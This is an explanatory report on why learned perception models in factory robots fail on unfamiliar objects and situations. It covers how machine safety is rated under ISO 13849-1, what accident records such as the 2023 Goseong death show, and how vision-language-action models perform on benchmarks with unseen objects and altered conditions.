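# Safety of learned perception in factories when objects and situations are unfamiliar

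## How learned perception fails on unfamiliar inputs, and how machine safety is measured

Industrial robots are programmable machines, mostly jointed arms, that move parts and tools in factories. For decades they repeated fixed movements, and every part had to lie exactly where the programmer had assumed it would. Many newer robots use cameras and a perception model, which is a trained model that turns sensor data into a description of what is present and where. Its output can guide the gripper to a part in a bin or determine whether the arm stops when someone approaches.

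Engineers train such a model instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect and label images, then run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The model usually works well on images that resemble its training data, but a factory also produces images that don't, such as a part from a new supplier, a worker kneeling under a conveyor, or low sun through a roof window. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution. The model's behaviour on them is hard to predict, and a robot that acts on its output can injure someone or wreck equipment. Machine builders have a long-established way of measuring safety, but it was developed for switches, relays and valves and is poorly suited to learned perception.

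### Why a classifier has no answer for "none of these"

The simplest perception model is a classifier, which assigns an image to one entry of a fixed list. Suppose the list holds a bracket, a bolt and a bushing. Every training picture shows one of the three, and training raises the score of the right entry relative to the other two. No training picture shows a glove, so training never penalises the model for classifying a glove as a bracket. Adding an "other" class helps only to the extent that someone can supply examples for it, and no set of examples can cover everything that is not a bracket, bolt or bushing. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the vast range of possible unknowns among the main obstacles.

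For each picture the model computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

Suppose a glove falls into the bin, and the model computes scores of 2.0 for the bracket, 0.5 for the bolt and 0.1 for the bushing. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to about 10.14. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives about 73%, 16% and 11%, so the system reports the glove as a bracket with 73% confidence.

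The formula depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 10 from all three, which gives −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9, leaves the percentages unchanged. The division therefore removes any information in the raw scores about how poorly the glove matched all three parts.

A classifier can catch some unfamiliar objects by refusing to answer when its confidence is low. *Open Horizons* (2025), which tests classifiers on six known classes of everyday images, gives the general rule: compute a further score $s(x)$ that rises with the unfamiliarity of the input $x$, choose a threshold $\tau$, and output the best class if $s(x) \leq \tau$ and "unknown" otherwise. The simplest choice for $s$ is one minus the top probability. With a cut-off at 80% confidence, the glove above is labelled unknown. But if a folded glove's outline gives the bracket a score of 5.0, with the other two scores unchanged,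 the glove is labelled a bracket with 98% confidence and the answer is accepted.

*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) measured how often classifiers are confident about images from classes they were not trained on. On three collections of plankton images, the classifiers were 96.4 to 97.6% accurate on known classes, but they gave a confidence above 90% to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the images from unknown classes. They assigned most images from each unknown category to one or a few particular known classes. In a factory, the same foreign object could therefore repeatedly trigger the same wrong grip. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found a similar problem with bird photographs. A classifier with a confidence threshold wrongly accepted 16.3% of the unknown birds overall, but 44.2%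 of those to which it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more. Better image features made the classifier more accurate and more confident, but high confidence was still no proof that a bird belonged to a known class.

The plankton and bird figures probably overstate the problem for obvious foreign objects, such as a glove among brackets, because an unknown plankton species looks a lot like the known ones. They are more relevant when a supplier has changed the bracket slightly and the old grip no longer holds it. There are better ways to score how unfamiliar an input is, many of them using the model's internal features, but each has to be added to the classifier and has its own errors.

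### A missed person leaves no trace

Most models used to find people are detectors, and they fail differently. A detector proposes boxes across the image, gives each box a score for each class, and discards every box whose scores all fall below a threshold. The resulting list can be empty, which is normal because for much of the day nobody stands next to the robot. But the list can also be empty because the detector didn't recognise a worker who was there, and the output is the same in both cases.

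*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure. Later software can question the 73% confidence attached to the glove, but the detector outputs nothing for the missed worker. In the paper's tests, the detector YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A person counted as found only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.5 and the overlap between its box and the true one was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. COCO is full of crowds and small distant figures, so a camera mounted over a robot cell should do better, but it can also do much worse. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a manual on machine controls from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives the example of a camera in a hall where the lights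 are out. The model predicts with high confidence that no person is in view. The manual suggests using an ordinary brightness sensor as a check.

An input can be unfamiliar in several ways, which call for different precautions. A glove in a bin of brackets is a new object. A worker in a fire protection suit is a known object with a new appearance, and so is a worker bending down to tie a shoe. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues attribute the bending case to training images in which people mostly walk or stand upright (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS). In a new situation, every object may be familiar and look as usual, but the circumstances differ, for example because the hall is dark or a carried box hides most of a person from the camera. Kurzidem and colleagues also warn that if all the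 good examples in a collection come from daytime and all the bad ones from the night, the model may learn to recognise brightness instead of the intended object.

How strange an image looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a detector will fail on it. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on images that had first passed through one of three older novelty checks. It found about 65% of the people in ordinary photographs and 67 or 68% in pictures with rain, snow or fog, but only 13 to 15% in cartoons. Unfamiliar inputs can make misses much more likely, but detectors also fail on familiar ones, as YOLOv8 did with roughly a third of the people in ordinary photographs.

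### From a wrong output to an injury

The effect of a perception error depends on what the model is used for. Task perception supports the work itself, such as locating and gripping a part, while safety perception protects people, typically by detecting a worker and stopping the robot. Both can use data from the same camera.

Errors in task perception can endanger people. If the model misjudges how a casting lies, the gripper may close near one end instead of the middle, and the casting can turn between the fingers and slip out when the arm accelerates. It may drop on the floor or on a foot at low speed, or fly off at high speed. A misjudged position can also drive the arm into the wall of the bin or into a fixture, and a gripping force chosen for a steel bracket can burst a container of solvent. A safeguard built to detect people may not prevent these accidents, because the system has not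 misjudged a person. Hauke and colleagues point out that a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks them) is the wrong device where parts may fly off. The machine then needs a physical guard that catches the part.

If a detector misses a worker who steps into a robot's reach, the controller receives no stop signal and the arm continues along its path at its programmed speed. Whether the worker is harmed depends on where the arm is going, how fast it is moving, whether the worker sees it in time, and whether another device reacts. Stopping for a person who is not there injures nobody directly, but it interrupts production and, if it happens often, gives staff a reason to switch the safeguard off. Hauke and colleagues report from experience that clumsy designs lead people to bypass protective devices. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023),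 a summary of changes to the main standard for machine controls, designers must now minimise the motivation to do so. A detector tuned to report a person at the slightest doubt is therefore not necessarily safer.

How strictly engineers treat the model also depends on which of the two jobs it does. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety that Hauke and colleagues describe, sorts uses of AI into levels. Level A1 covers AI that makes automated decisions within a safety-relevant system, such as a person detector that stops a robot. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. Level D requires enough separation between the AI and the safety function to rule out any effect. Task perception often belongs at level C, although builders would prefer level D, because a picking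 robot that keeps dropping parts brings people into the cell to collect them, and the safeguard has to act each time they enter.

### Functional safety, performance levels and PFH_D

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system acting correctly and on time. The work starts with a risk assessment. In the procedure that Hauke and colleagues set out, the designer first considers the machine without safeguards, defines its limits, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards in every phase of its life. Setting up, clearing faults and cleaning count as much as automatic running. These three tasks also make people crouch, lie down and reach into odd places, which are postures that training images lack. For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm would be and how probable, given how often people are exposed, how likely the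 dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the designer first changes the machine itself, then adds protective devices. Warnings alone are acceptable only in exceptional cases.

Many protective devices work through a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. A typical safety function stops all dangerous movement of a robot when a person enters its working area. ISO 13849-1 requires a precise description of each safety function. According to DGUV's summary, this includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the safe state that the reaction must reach, and the time allowed to reach it.

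Learned perception makes the first of these entries, the trigger, hard to specify. Anyone can test whether a beam is broken, but specifying "a person is present" requires defining a person in terms of pixels. Engineers use machine learning because nobody can write that definition. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that the training data take the place of the specification. To help organize the data, they define an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which the system should work, such as light levels and walking speeds. Anything missing from the data or the domain is also missing from the specification.

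A safe state is a condition in which the machine poses no unacceptable danger. Standstill is often a safe state, but an arm that loses power while holding a load may sink unless a brake engages. In a paper-cutting machine that Hauke and colleagues analyze in detail, the operator keeps both hands on two buttons during the cut. If one hand lets go, the blade and the clamping beam must return to their upper position, and the machine has 250 milliseconds to respond.

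The next step is to decide how reliable the function has to be. The standard grades reliability in five performance levels (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The level a function needs depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. The paper cutter needs PL e because the injury would be serious and probably permanent, hands come near the blade more than once every 15 minutes, and escape is hardly possible. PL d is a common target for collaborative robots, which share their space with people, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

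Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the standard shortens the symbol to PFH and uses the term "average frequency", without technical changes. The last column of the table converts the rates into hours.

| Performance level | PFH_D, per hour | Operating hours per dangerous failure, on average |
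|---|---|---|
| a | from 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | from 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

For a machine running continuously, PL b means one dangerous failure in about 11 to 38 years, and PL d means one in about 114 to 1,140 years. A thousand robot cells running continuously at the highest failure rate PL d allows would together have almost nine dangerous failures a year.

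A safety function usually consists of a sensor, some logic and a drive, and the failure rates of these parts add up. Suppose a camera system contributes 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the drive 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each part is within PL d on its own, but the sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the function as a whole reaches only PL c. The function also cannot exceed the PL of its lowest-rated part, so a person detector at PL b limits the entire stop function to PL b or below, even if the brakes are rated higher.

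### Breaking down and falling short

These numbers describe random hardware faults, such as a contact welding shut, a valve sticking or a memory cell flipping. Manufacturers can estimate how often such faults occur, and the standard's method combines the lifetimes of the components with the arrangement of channels and the share of faults that self-tests catch.

A perception system can miss a person even when every component works as built. A camera may deliver a sharp picture of a crouching worker, for example, and the model may still detect nobody. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function was never good enough for the situation. Out-of-distribution inputs mostly cause problems of this kind. The term "functional insufficiency" comes from work on road vehicles, as does "triggering condition", the name for a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. ISO 13849-1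 has a related concept, the systematic failure. Hauke and colleagues explain that only a change in the design, the manufacturing or the way of operating can remove the cause of such a failure. They list use in the wrong environment among the causes, and note that even the best failure figures don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. The definition of a performance level has the same limit, since it covers the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", in the wording that the component maker IDEC reproduces.

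The terms vary slightly between papers. Hauke and colleagues call a failure random when a component gives out. For Kurzidem and colleagues, random errors come from noise in the data, while systematic errors are the functional insufficiencies, which come from wrong assumptions or gaps in the training set. Both would class the case of the crouching worker as systematic.

The usual defences against breakdown don't work well against unfamiliar inputs. A second camera of the same type, running the same model, protects against the first one failing. But if it views the scene from a similar angle, it will probably miss the same crouching worker, because both channels have the same gap. Self-tests find nothing because there is no fault. Diversity can help, meaning a second channel that works on a different principle, such as motion detection without a learned model. The standard offers little guidance,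 and DGUV notes that its section on software contains no specific requirements for AI. TR 5469 does have a class for AI technology that engineers cannot verify by existing safety standards, even with additional methods. According to Hauke and colleagues, it states that no adequate set of properties and techniques was known at the time of publication for reducing the risk of using such technology in a safety function.

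An insufficiency can still be translated roughly to the PFH_D scale, although the standard calculates from component lifetimes and learned weights have none. Suppose a detector always misses a crouching worker, and somebody crouches within reach of the moving arm once every 500 hours. If nothing else stops the arm, the safety function fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit of PL d and 200 times that of PL b. To get below the PL d limit, the detector would have to miss fewer than one crouching worker in 2,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent test cases without a miss. Part of the difficulty lies outside the model, because the failure rate also depends on how often people crouch near the arm. If the same detector were moved to a cell where somebody crouches every hour to clear a jam, the failure rate would rise five-hundredfold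 with no change to the weights.

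## The 2023 death at a South Korean vegetable plant, and what accident records show

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a technician at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, a county in southern South Korea. Two days later, police said the robot's sensor had probably detected a real box. Early news reports had said the robot mistook the man for a box of peppers, which would make his death a clear case of a fatal perception error.

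### The accident in Goseong

The robot was one of two at the plant that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The technician was in his 40s and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. According to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box*, he was checking the robot's sensor ahead of a test run. He had planned the test for 6 November, but reported problems with the sensor delayed it by two days. The Independent dates the accident to Wednesday the 8th. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*, which relies on the Goseong police, gives the time as about 7:45 p.m. on Tuesday the 7th, and the Associated Press also gives Tuesday. So he was probably working on the sensor the evening before the postponed test.

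The arm grabbed him and pressed his upper body against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. He was taken to a hospital but died of his injuries. The reports agree on these facts but differ on what made the arm move.

Both explanations came from the police. On 8 November the news agency Yonhap cited them as saying that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The agency AFP repeated the claim, which appeared in The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), among other places. On 9 November police spoke to the Associated Press, whose report ran in The Star as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said that the machine simply moves boxes onto pallets and is not an advanced, AI-powered robot. A second official, who spoke anonymously because he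 was not authorised to talk to reporters, said that security footage appeared to show the technician carrying a box as he approached the robot, and that the box had probably triggered the arm. He flatly denied that the robot had confused a human with a box, a denial also carried in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

The second explanation is better supported because it is more specific and draws on video, but it is one anonymous official's interpretation of that video, given during the investigation. None of the reports identifies the type of sensor. Kang ruled out advanced AI but did not explain how the machine recognised a box.

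Police also told the Associated Press that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine, although they were still examining whether the machine was defective or badly designed. The news coverage ends there, with no charge, ruling or official finding on the cause. Korean police or court files may record a later outcome.

### A correct detection can start a dangerous movement

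In a simple palletising cell, the arm waits until a sensor signals that a box is at the pick-up point. That signal is the only condition for starting a fixed cycle, in which the controller moves the arm to that point, closes the gripper, lifts the load and carries it to the pallet.

The sensor's detection was correct if the technician was holding a box where the sensor could register it, and wrong if the sensor registered his body as a box. The arm makes the same movement in both cases because nothing in the start condition refers to people. A more accurate box detector would have helped only in the second case. If police were right that he was holding a box, better recognition could even add to the danger, since a model trained to find boxes at any angle and partly covered would be more likely to detect one in somebody's arms.

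The box sensor was for task perception. Protecting the technician was the role of a separate safety function that keeps the arm still while anyone is within reach, such as a fence with a switch on the gate or a scanner that stops the arm for any object. The published police statements don't make clear whether the cell had such a device, whether it was active that evening, or why the man was carrying a box. He may have been using the box to test the sensor, and the arm would have had to be live if he wanted to see the robot respond.

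"Human error" therefore explains little. The risk assessment has to cover setting-up work and foreseeable misuse, and assessors can easily foresee that a technician might hold a box near a box sensor.

At least one earlier death in the United States happened in a similar way. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) mentions a robotic platform that struck and killed a worker when a light sensor tripped unintentionally. A light sensor uses no learned model, and the machine can still kill someone when the sensor works as designed.

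### Most victims are not doing routine production work

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, according to the descriptions, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the victim. Maintenance was under way in at least 24. The kind of maintenance was recorded for 17 of those 24 deaths, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

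South Korean figures show a similar pattern. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation. Lee and colleagues note that the accidents during operation also involved abnormal tasks. In typical cases, someone removed foreign matter without properly stopping the robot, or the robot started suddenly while someone dealt with an emergency.

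This pattern dates back to at least 1979, when Robert Williams died at a Ford plant in Michigan. Posch's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) reports that the automated inventory system had a problem, so Williams climbed into the storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. In Japan in 1981, the maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence to fix a robot and accidentally activated it. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 1984 case in which a robot pinned a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience against a safety pole. According to Posch, the operator had crossed the safety rail to clean up scrap metal and was caught by the back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought safe.

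Learned perception can make these visits more frequent, because someone has to collect dropped parts and clean and adjust the cameras and sensors. A 2020 entry in *Accident Search Results*, an index kept by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), records an employee who broke a leg while adjusting a sensor on what appears to be a robot.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. A model that reliably finds whole people could still miss a hand reaching into the machine.

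### Why the records rarely mention perception

Even the number of robot deaths is uncertain. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, while Layne found 41 for a period two years longer. The US classification of injury sources has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided" and then checked each hit. He thinks the search probably missed some deaths. There is also no agreed definition of a robot, which may partly explain the gap between the two counts.

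In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) assembled what they describe as the largest set of robot-related injury claims so far, with 1,076 cases. In about 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robot parts, rather than being hit by a robot. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades. The researchers suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate a rate.

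Each Ohio claim includes a description of one to three sentences. Reviewers read these to establish whether the robot was in a cage and whether its power was on, but they couldn't tell about the cage in 55% of cases or about the power in 33%. Their search terms included "machine vision" and "obstacle detect", but they did not classify the claims by what the robot's sensors had registered. The descriptions probably lacked the detail for this, since one that omits whether there was a cage is unlikely to include a model's failure to detect a crouching worker.

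Other official records are as brief. OSHA's index has one line per accident. One line reports that a robotic palletiser, the same general type of machine as in Goseong, killed a person in January 2021, without recording what started it. In Japan, the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a monthly list of fatal accidents, describes an agency worker's death on a welding line in a single sentence. In June 2025 the worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment, was caught by the robot, and died in January 2026. The entry classes the accident as "caught in or between" and the cause as "industrial robot", and includes nothing about sensing.

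The categories used in fuller investigations can also hide a perception failure. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of their 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, which includes entering dangerous places. If a learned detector failed to detect a worker who had walked into the robot's reach, an investigator using this scheme could correctly record the accident as unsafe entry without noting the detector's failure. Prosecutors are concerned with criminal liability. The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* reports that, after a worker died in a conveyor accident in South Korea, prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the company's head under the law on serious accidents. They could decide that without establishing what any sensor had registered.

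An investigator trying to trace an injury to learned perception would need the camera images from the seconds before the accident, the exact version of the model and a log of its output. If the model missed a person, its output may be an empty list, so without the images the investigator would have little evidence to distinguish a miss from a late stop or a switched-off safeguard.

Accident records can also wrongly attribute an accident to AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the Goseong death as incident 599. One of the reports filed under it is The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023). The police said the robot was not AI-powered, but anyone counting the database's entries would include it.

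None of these studies and official records identifies an injury caused by a learned model misjudging something unfamiliar. This is only weak evidence that such injuries are rare. Layne's data end in 2017, those of Lee and colleagues in 2019, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the newest systems. Layne also notes that most of his cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. The records leave out near misses and accidents that damaged only equipment.

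Even a complete and current injury record with no such case in it would be weak evidence that dangerous failures are rare. If a fleet of robots runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, the failure rate is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence, assuming a constant rate. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, therefore takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which 1,000 robot cells running continuously would reach in about four months. But this calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. A detector that misses a worker has failed dangerously even if the arm is moving the other way, and an injury record would not include that failure. If one miss in 100 led to a recorded injury, the same 1,000 cells would have to run for about 34 years without a recorded injury to show that the rate is below the same limit. If investigators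 also recognised perception as the cause of only one in ten of those injuries, it would take about 340 years.

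## Robot control models tested on unseen objects and altered conditions

Accident records contain too little about perception to show how often newer robots fail on unfamiliar things. Researchers can test this directly by presenting a robot with an object or scene that was absent from its training data and counting the failures. Many recent tests of this kind involve vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. How far a VLA's success rate falls depends heavily on what has changed. In some tests, the best model's success rate fell by only a few percentage points when the object was new, while in others, a model that had succeeded over 90% of the time failed almost every time after the camera was shifted.

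### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

In a conventional picking cell, a perception model locates the part and a separate planner computes a path to it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces both. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on large collections of pictures and text, and attach an action module. They then train the combination on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, which include the camera images, an instruction and the movement that followed. As Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) explain in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, the model learns to predict movements directly from the camera images and the instruction.

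Some VLAs produce a movement as a string of symbols, in the way a language model produces words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats robot commands as a special type of language. Others, including π0 from the American company Physical Intelligence, use a method called flow matching. The action module starts with a block of random numbers $A_0$ and corrects it in small steps:

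$$A_{\tau+\delta} = A_\tau + \delta \, v(A_\tau, o)$$

Here $o$ stands for the images, the instruction and the current joint positions, $v$ is the correction the model has learned to compute, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. With a step size $\delta$ of 0.1, ten corrections turn the random numbers into the next action chunk, a stretch of movement that covers several control steps. If the robot takes 25 control steps per second and completes a ten-step chunk before it computes the next one, the arm moves for 0.4 seconds before a new image can change its course. At half a metre per second, it covers 20 centimetres in that time.

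The action module always produces a movement because, like the classifier that had to label a glove as a bracket, bolt or bushing, it has no output for "none of these". With an unfamiliar part, the learned corrections may lead to a good grip or a bad one.

In the conventional cell, an engineer can put a check between perception and motion, such as rejecting any reported position outside the bin. A VLA usually reports no position, so engineers can't inspect the perception result separately before the robot acts on it. If the model misjudges where a part lies, the first visible sign is the arm moving to the wrong place. Engineers can still limit the arm's speed and reach, or add a failure detector that monitors the model while it runs.

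### Four household tasks on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues compared four models on the same robot, which has two seven-jointed arms, each with a two-finger gripper. It worked at a table one metre square, with one camera overhead and one on each wrist. The robot had to wipe a dish with a sponge, take the lid off a pot and put a sponge inside, unzip a laptop bag, and fold a pair of shorts twice. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of the first three tasks and 200 of the last.

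Each model was tested in three settings. In the first, the objects and their positions matched the demonstrations. In the second, the same objects lay in random positions. In the third, the positions were random and the objects were new. For example, a yellow toy doughnut replaced the sponge, and the bag had a different colour or material. The lighting and the white tabletop stayed the same throughout.

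π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT are VLAs. The fourth model, ACT, is a smaller model from 2023 that learns a single task from demonstrations and takes no instructions. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks.

| Model | Known objects, familiar positions | Known objects, random positions | New objects, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
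| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

From the first setting to the third, π0's success rate fell by 13.8 percentage points and ACT's by 42.8. Unfamiliar objects explain only part of these drops, because the positions changed too. Moving the known objects lowered ACT's success rate by 30.5 points, and replacing them lowered it by another 12.3. For π0, the two drops were 5.5 and 8.3 points. ACT therefore failed mainly because it had learned where things lay in the demonstrations, although new objects also removed more than two thirds of its remaining success.

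The averages combine tasks with very different results. With new objects in random positions, π0 wiped the dish in 81% of attempts, compared with 87% in the familiar setting. On the bag task, its success rate fell from 67% to 37%, and most of that drop came with the new bags rather than the new positions. A zipper tab is small, and some of the bags were also partly covered. Successful attempts could also take longer, averaging 34 seconds for an unfamiliar dish and 15 for a familiar one.

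Small differences in these figures mean little. Zhang and colleagues report 50 trials for each combination of model, task and setting, which would make 2,400 in all. But with 50 trials each success adds two percentage points, so odd rates such as 87% and 81% are impossible. The real number of trials is therefore unclear. If it was about 50, a measured rate of 81% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 90%. π0's loss on the dish could then be due to chance, but ACT's drop is much too large for that.

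### Near misses and their causes

The researchers also classified 180 failures, including some from a simulation, by the first error in each. Misaligned grasps made up 32%, releases at the wrong time or place 18%, and gradual drift from the intended path 15%. In another 10%, the robot did something other than what it was instructed to do. In one run, it began to wash the dish when told to put the sponge in the pot.

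When known objects lay in random positions, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then failed because it was slightly out of line, by less than a centimetre in the sponge task. Zhang and colleagues attribute only 9% of the failures directly to misaligned perception, but they trace the grasping errors mainly to inaccurate visual localisation and noisy depth measurements. Perception therefore probably contributed to far more than 9% of the failures.

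Gripping a sponge off-centre is harmless, but a casting gripped that way can slip out when the arm moves. The benchmark can't show how often this would happen, because it records only whether the robot completed the task. A gripper that closes on air, a dropped object and a safety stop all count as the same failure.

### What separates π0 from ACT

Both models learned the four tasks from the same demonstrations, one task at a time. ACT was trained from scratch, but π0 had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks and seven types of robot, and its vision-language part had learned from pictures and text before that. This broad earlier training is the most obvious explanation for π0's better results, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason.

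Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because π0 is also much larger than ACT and generates its movements differently. Broad training was not enough for the other two VLAs, which had both learned from about a million recordings but succeeded in only about 13% of familiar trials. The researchers trained those two on data from all the tasks together, which may have put them at a disadvantage. OpenVLA-OFT reaches 97% on a well-known set of simulated tasks, so its poor result is probably due more to how it was adapted to this robot than to a general inability to handle objects.

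The scores of OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B had already dropped below 7% when the known objects were moved, so they could barely fall further when new objects replaced the known ones. The near absence of a further drop is therefore doubtful evidence for the stronger object understanding that Zhang and colleagues infer from it.

Objects described as "unseen" may still resemble things in π0's extensive earlier training data. The particular toy doughnut was new, but pictures of doughnuts, dishes and bags are common on the web, and π0 could benefit from similar examples. A casting that one company makes for one machine may resemble nothing in that data. π0's modest drop in performance on household objects is therefore weak evidence that it would perform equally well on unusual industrial parts.

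### Altered conditions in simulation

A real robot can run only so many trials, so most large tests use simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and changed seven conditions one at a time. It tested ten models, some of which are versions of the same one. The table shows success rates for π0, OpenVLA-OFT and the average of all ten.

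| Condition changed | Average of ten models | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Position or angle of the fixed camera | 28.5% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 30.5% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout of the objects | 60.9% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
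| Background textures | 67.5% | 78.5% | 92.4% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst cases as a fall from 95% to below 30%, but several models did much worse. π0, the most robust model on the real robot, succeeded in only 6.6% of attempts when the arm started from a different pose. Zhang and colleagues had not changed the starting pose or the camera, so a model can look robust in one test and fragile in another, depending on what the testers vary.

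Part of the difference between models comes from where their cameras are mounted. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and gives a close view of the object even if the fixed camera is shifted. OpenVLA-OFT uses both, and a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts when the fixed camera moved. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts using the wrist view alone. When all images were black, almost no attempts succeeded.

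The researchers then split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, including π0, but moving the target object made their performance much worse. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on memorised positions than on recognising the object. ACT's results on the real robot fit that explanation, but π0's don't, perhaps because the real-robot demonstrations already covered a wide range of positions.

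Changing the wording of instructions did comparatively little damage, but other tests suggest this was because the instructions had little effect on the robot's movements. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. During training, the scene alone had probably been enough to predict the right movement. Telling such a robot to leave the solvent container alone would therefore not be a safeguard in a workshop.

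### Covered objects and extra objects

Fei and colleagues changed mainly the scene and the instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, also disturbed the signals inside the robot, such as its measured joint positions and the commands to its motors. They ran seven models through 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 simulated attempts. To compare models that start from different levels, they divide the success rate under disturbance by the undisturbed one:

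$$RR = \frac{SR_{\text{disturbed}}}{SR_{\text{undisturbed}}}$$

The ratio is the share of its normal success rate that a model retains when conditions are disturbed. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 97.0% of undisturbed attempts and 62.7% of disturbed ones, so it retained 64.6%. That was the best result, and the worst was 50.2%.

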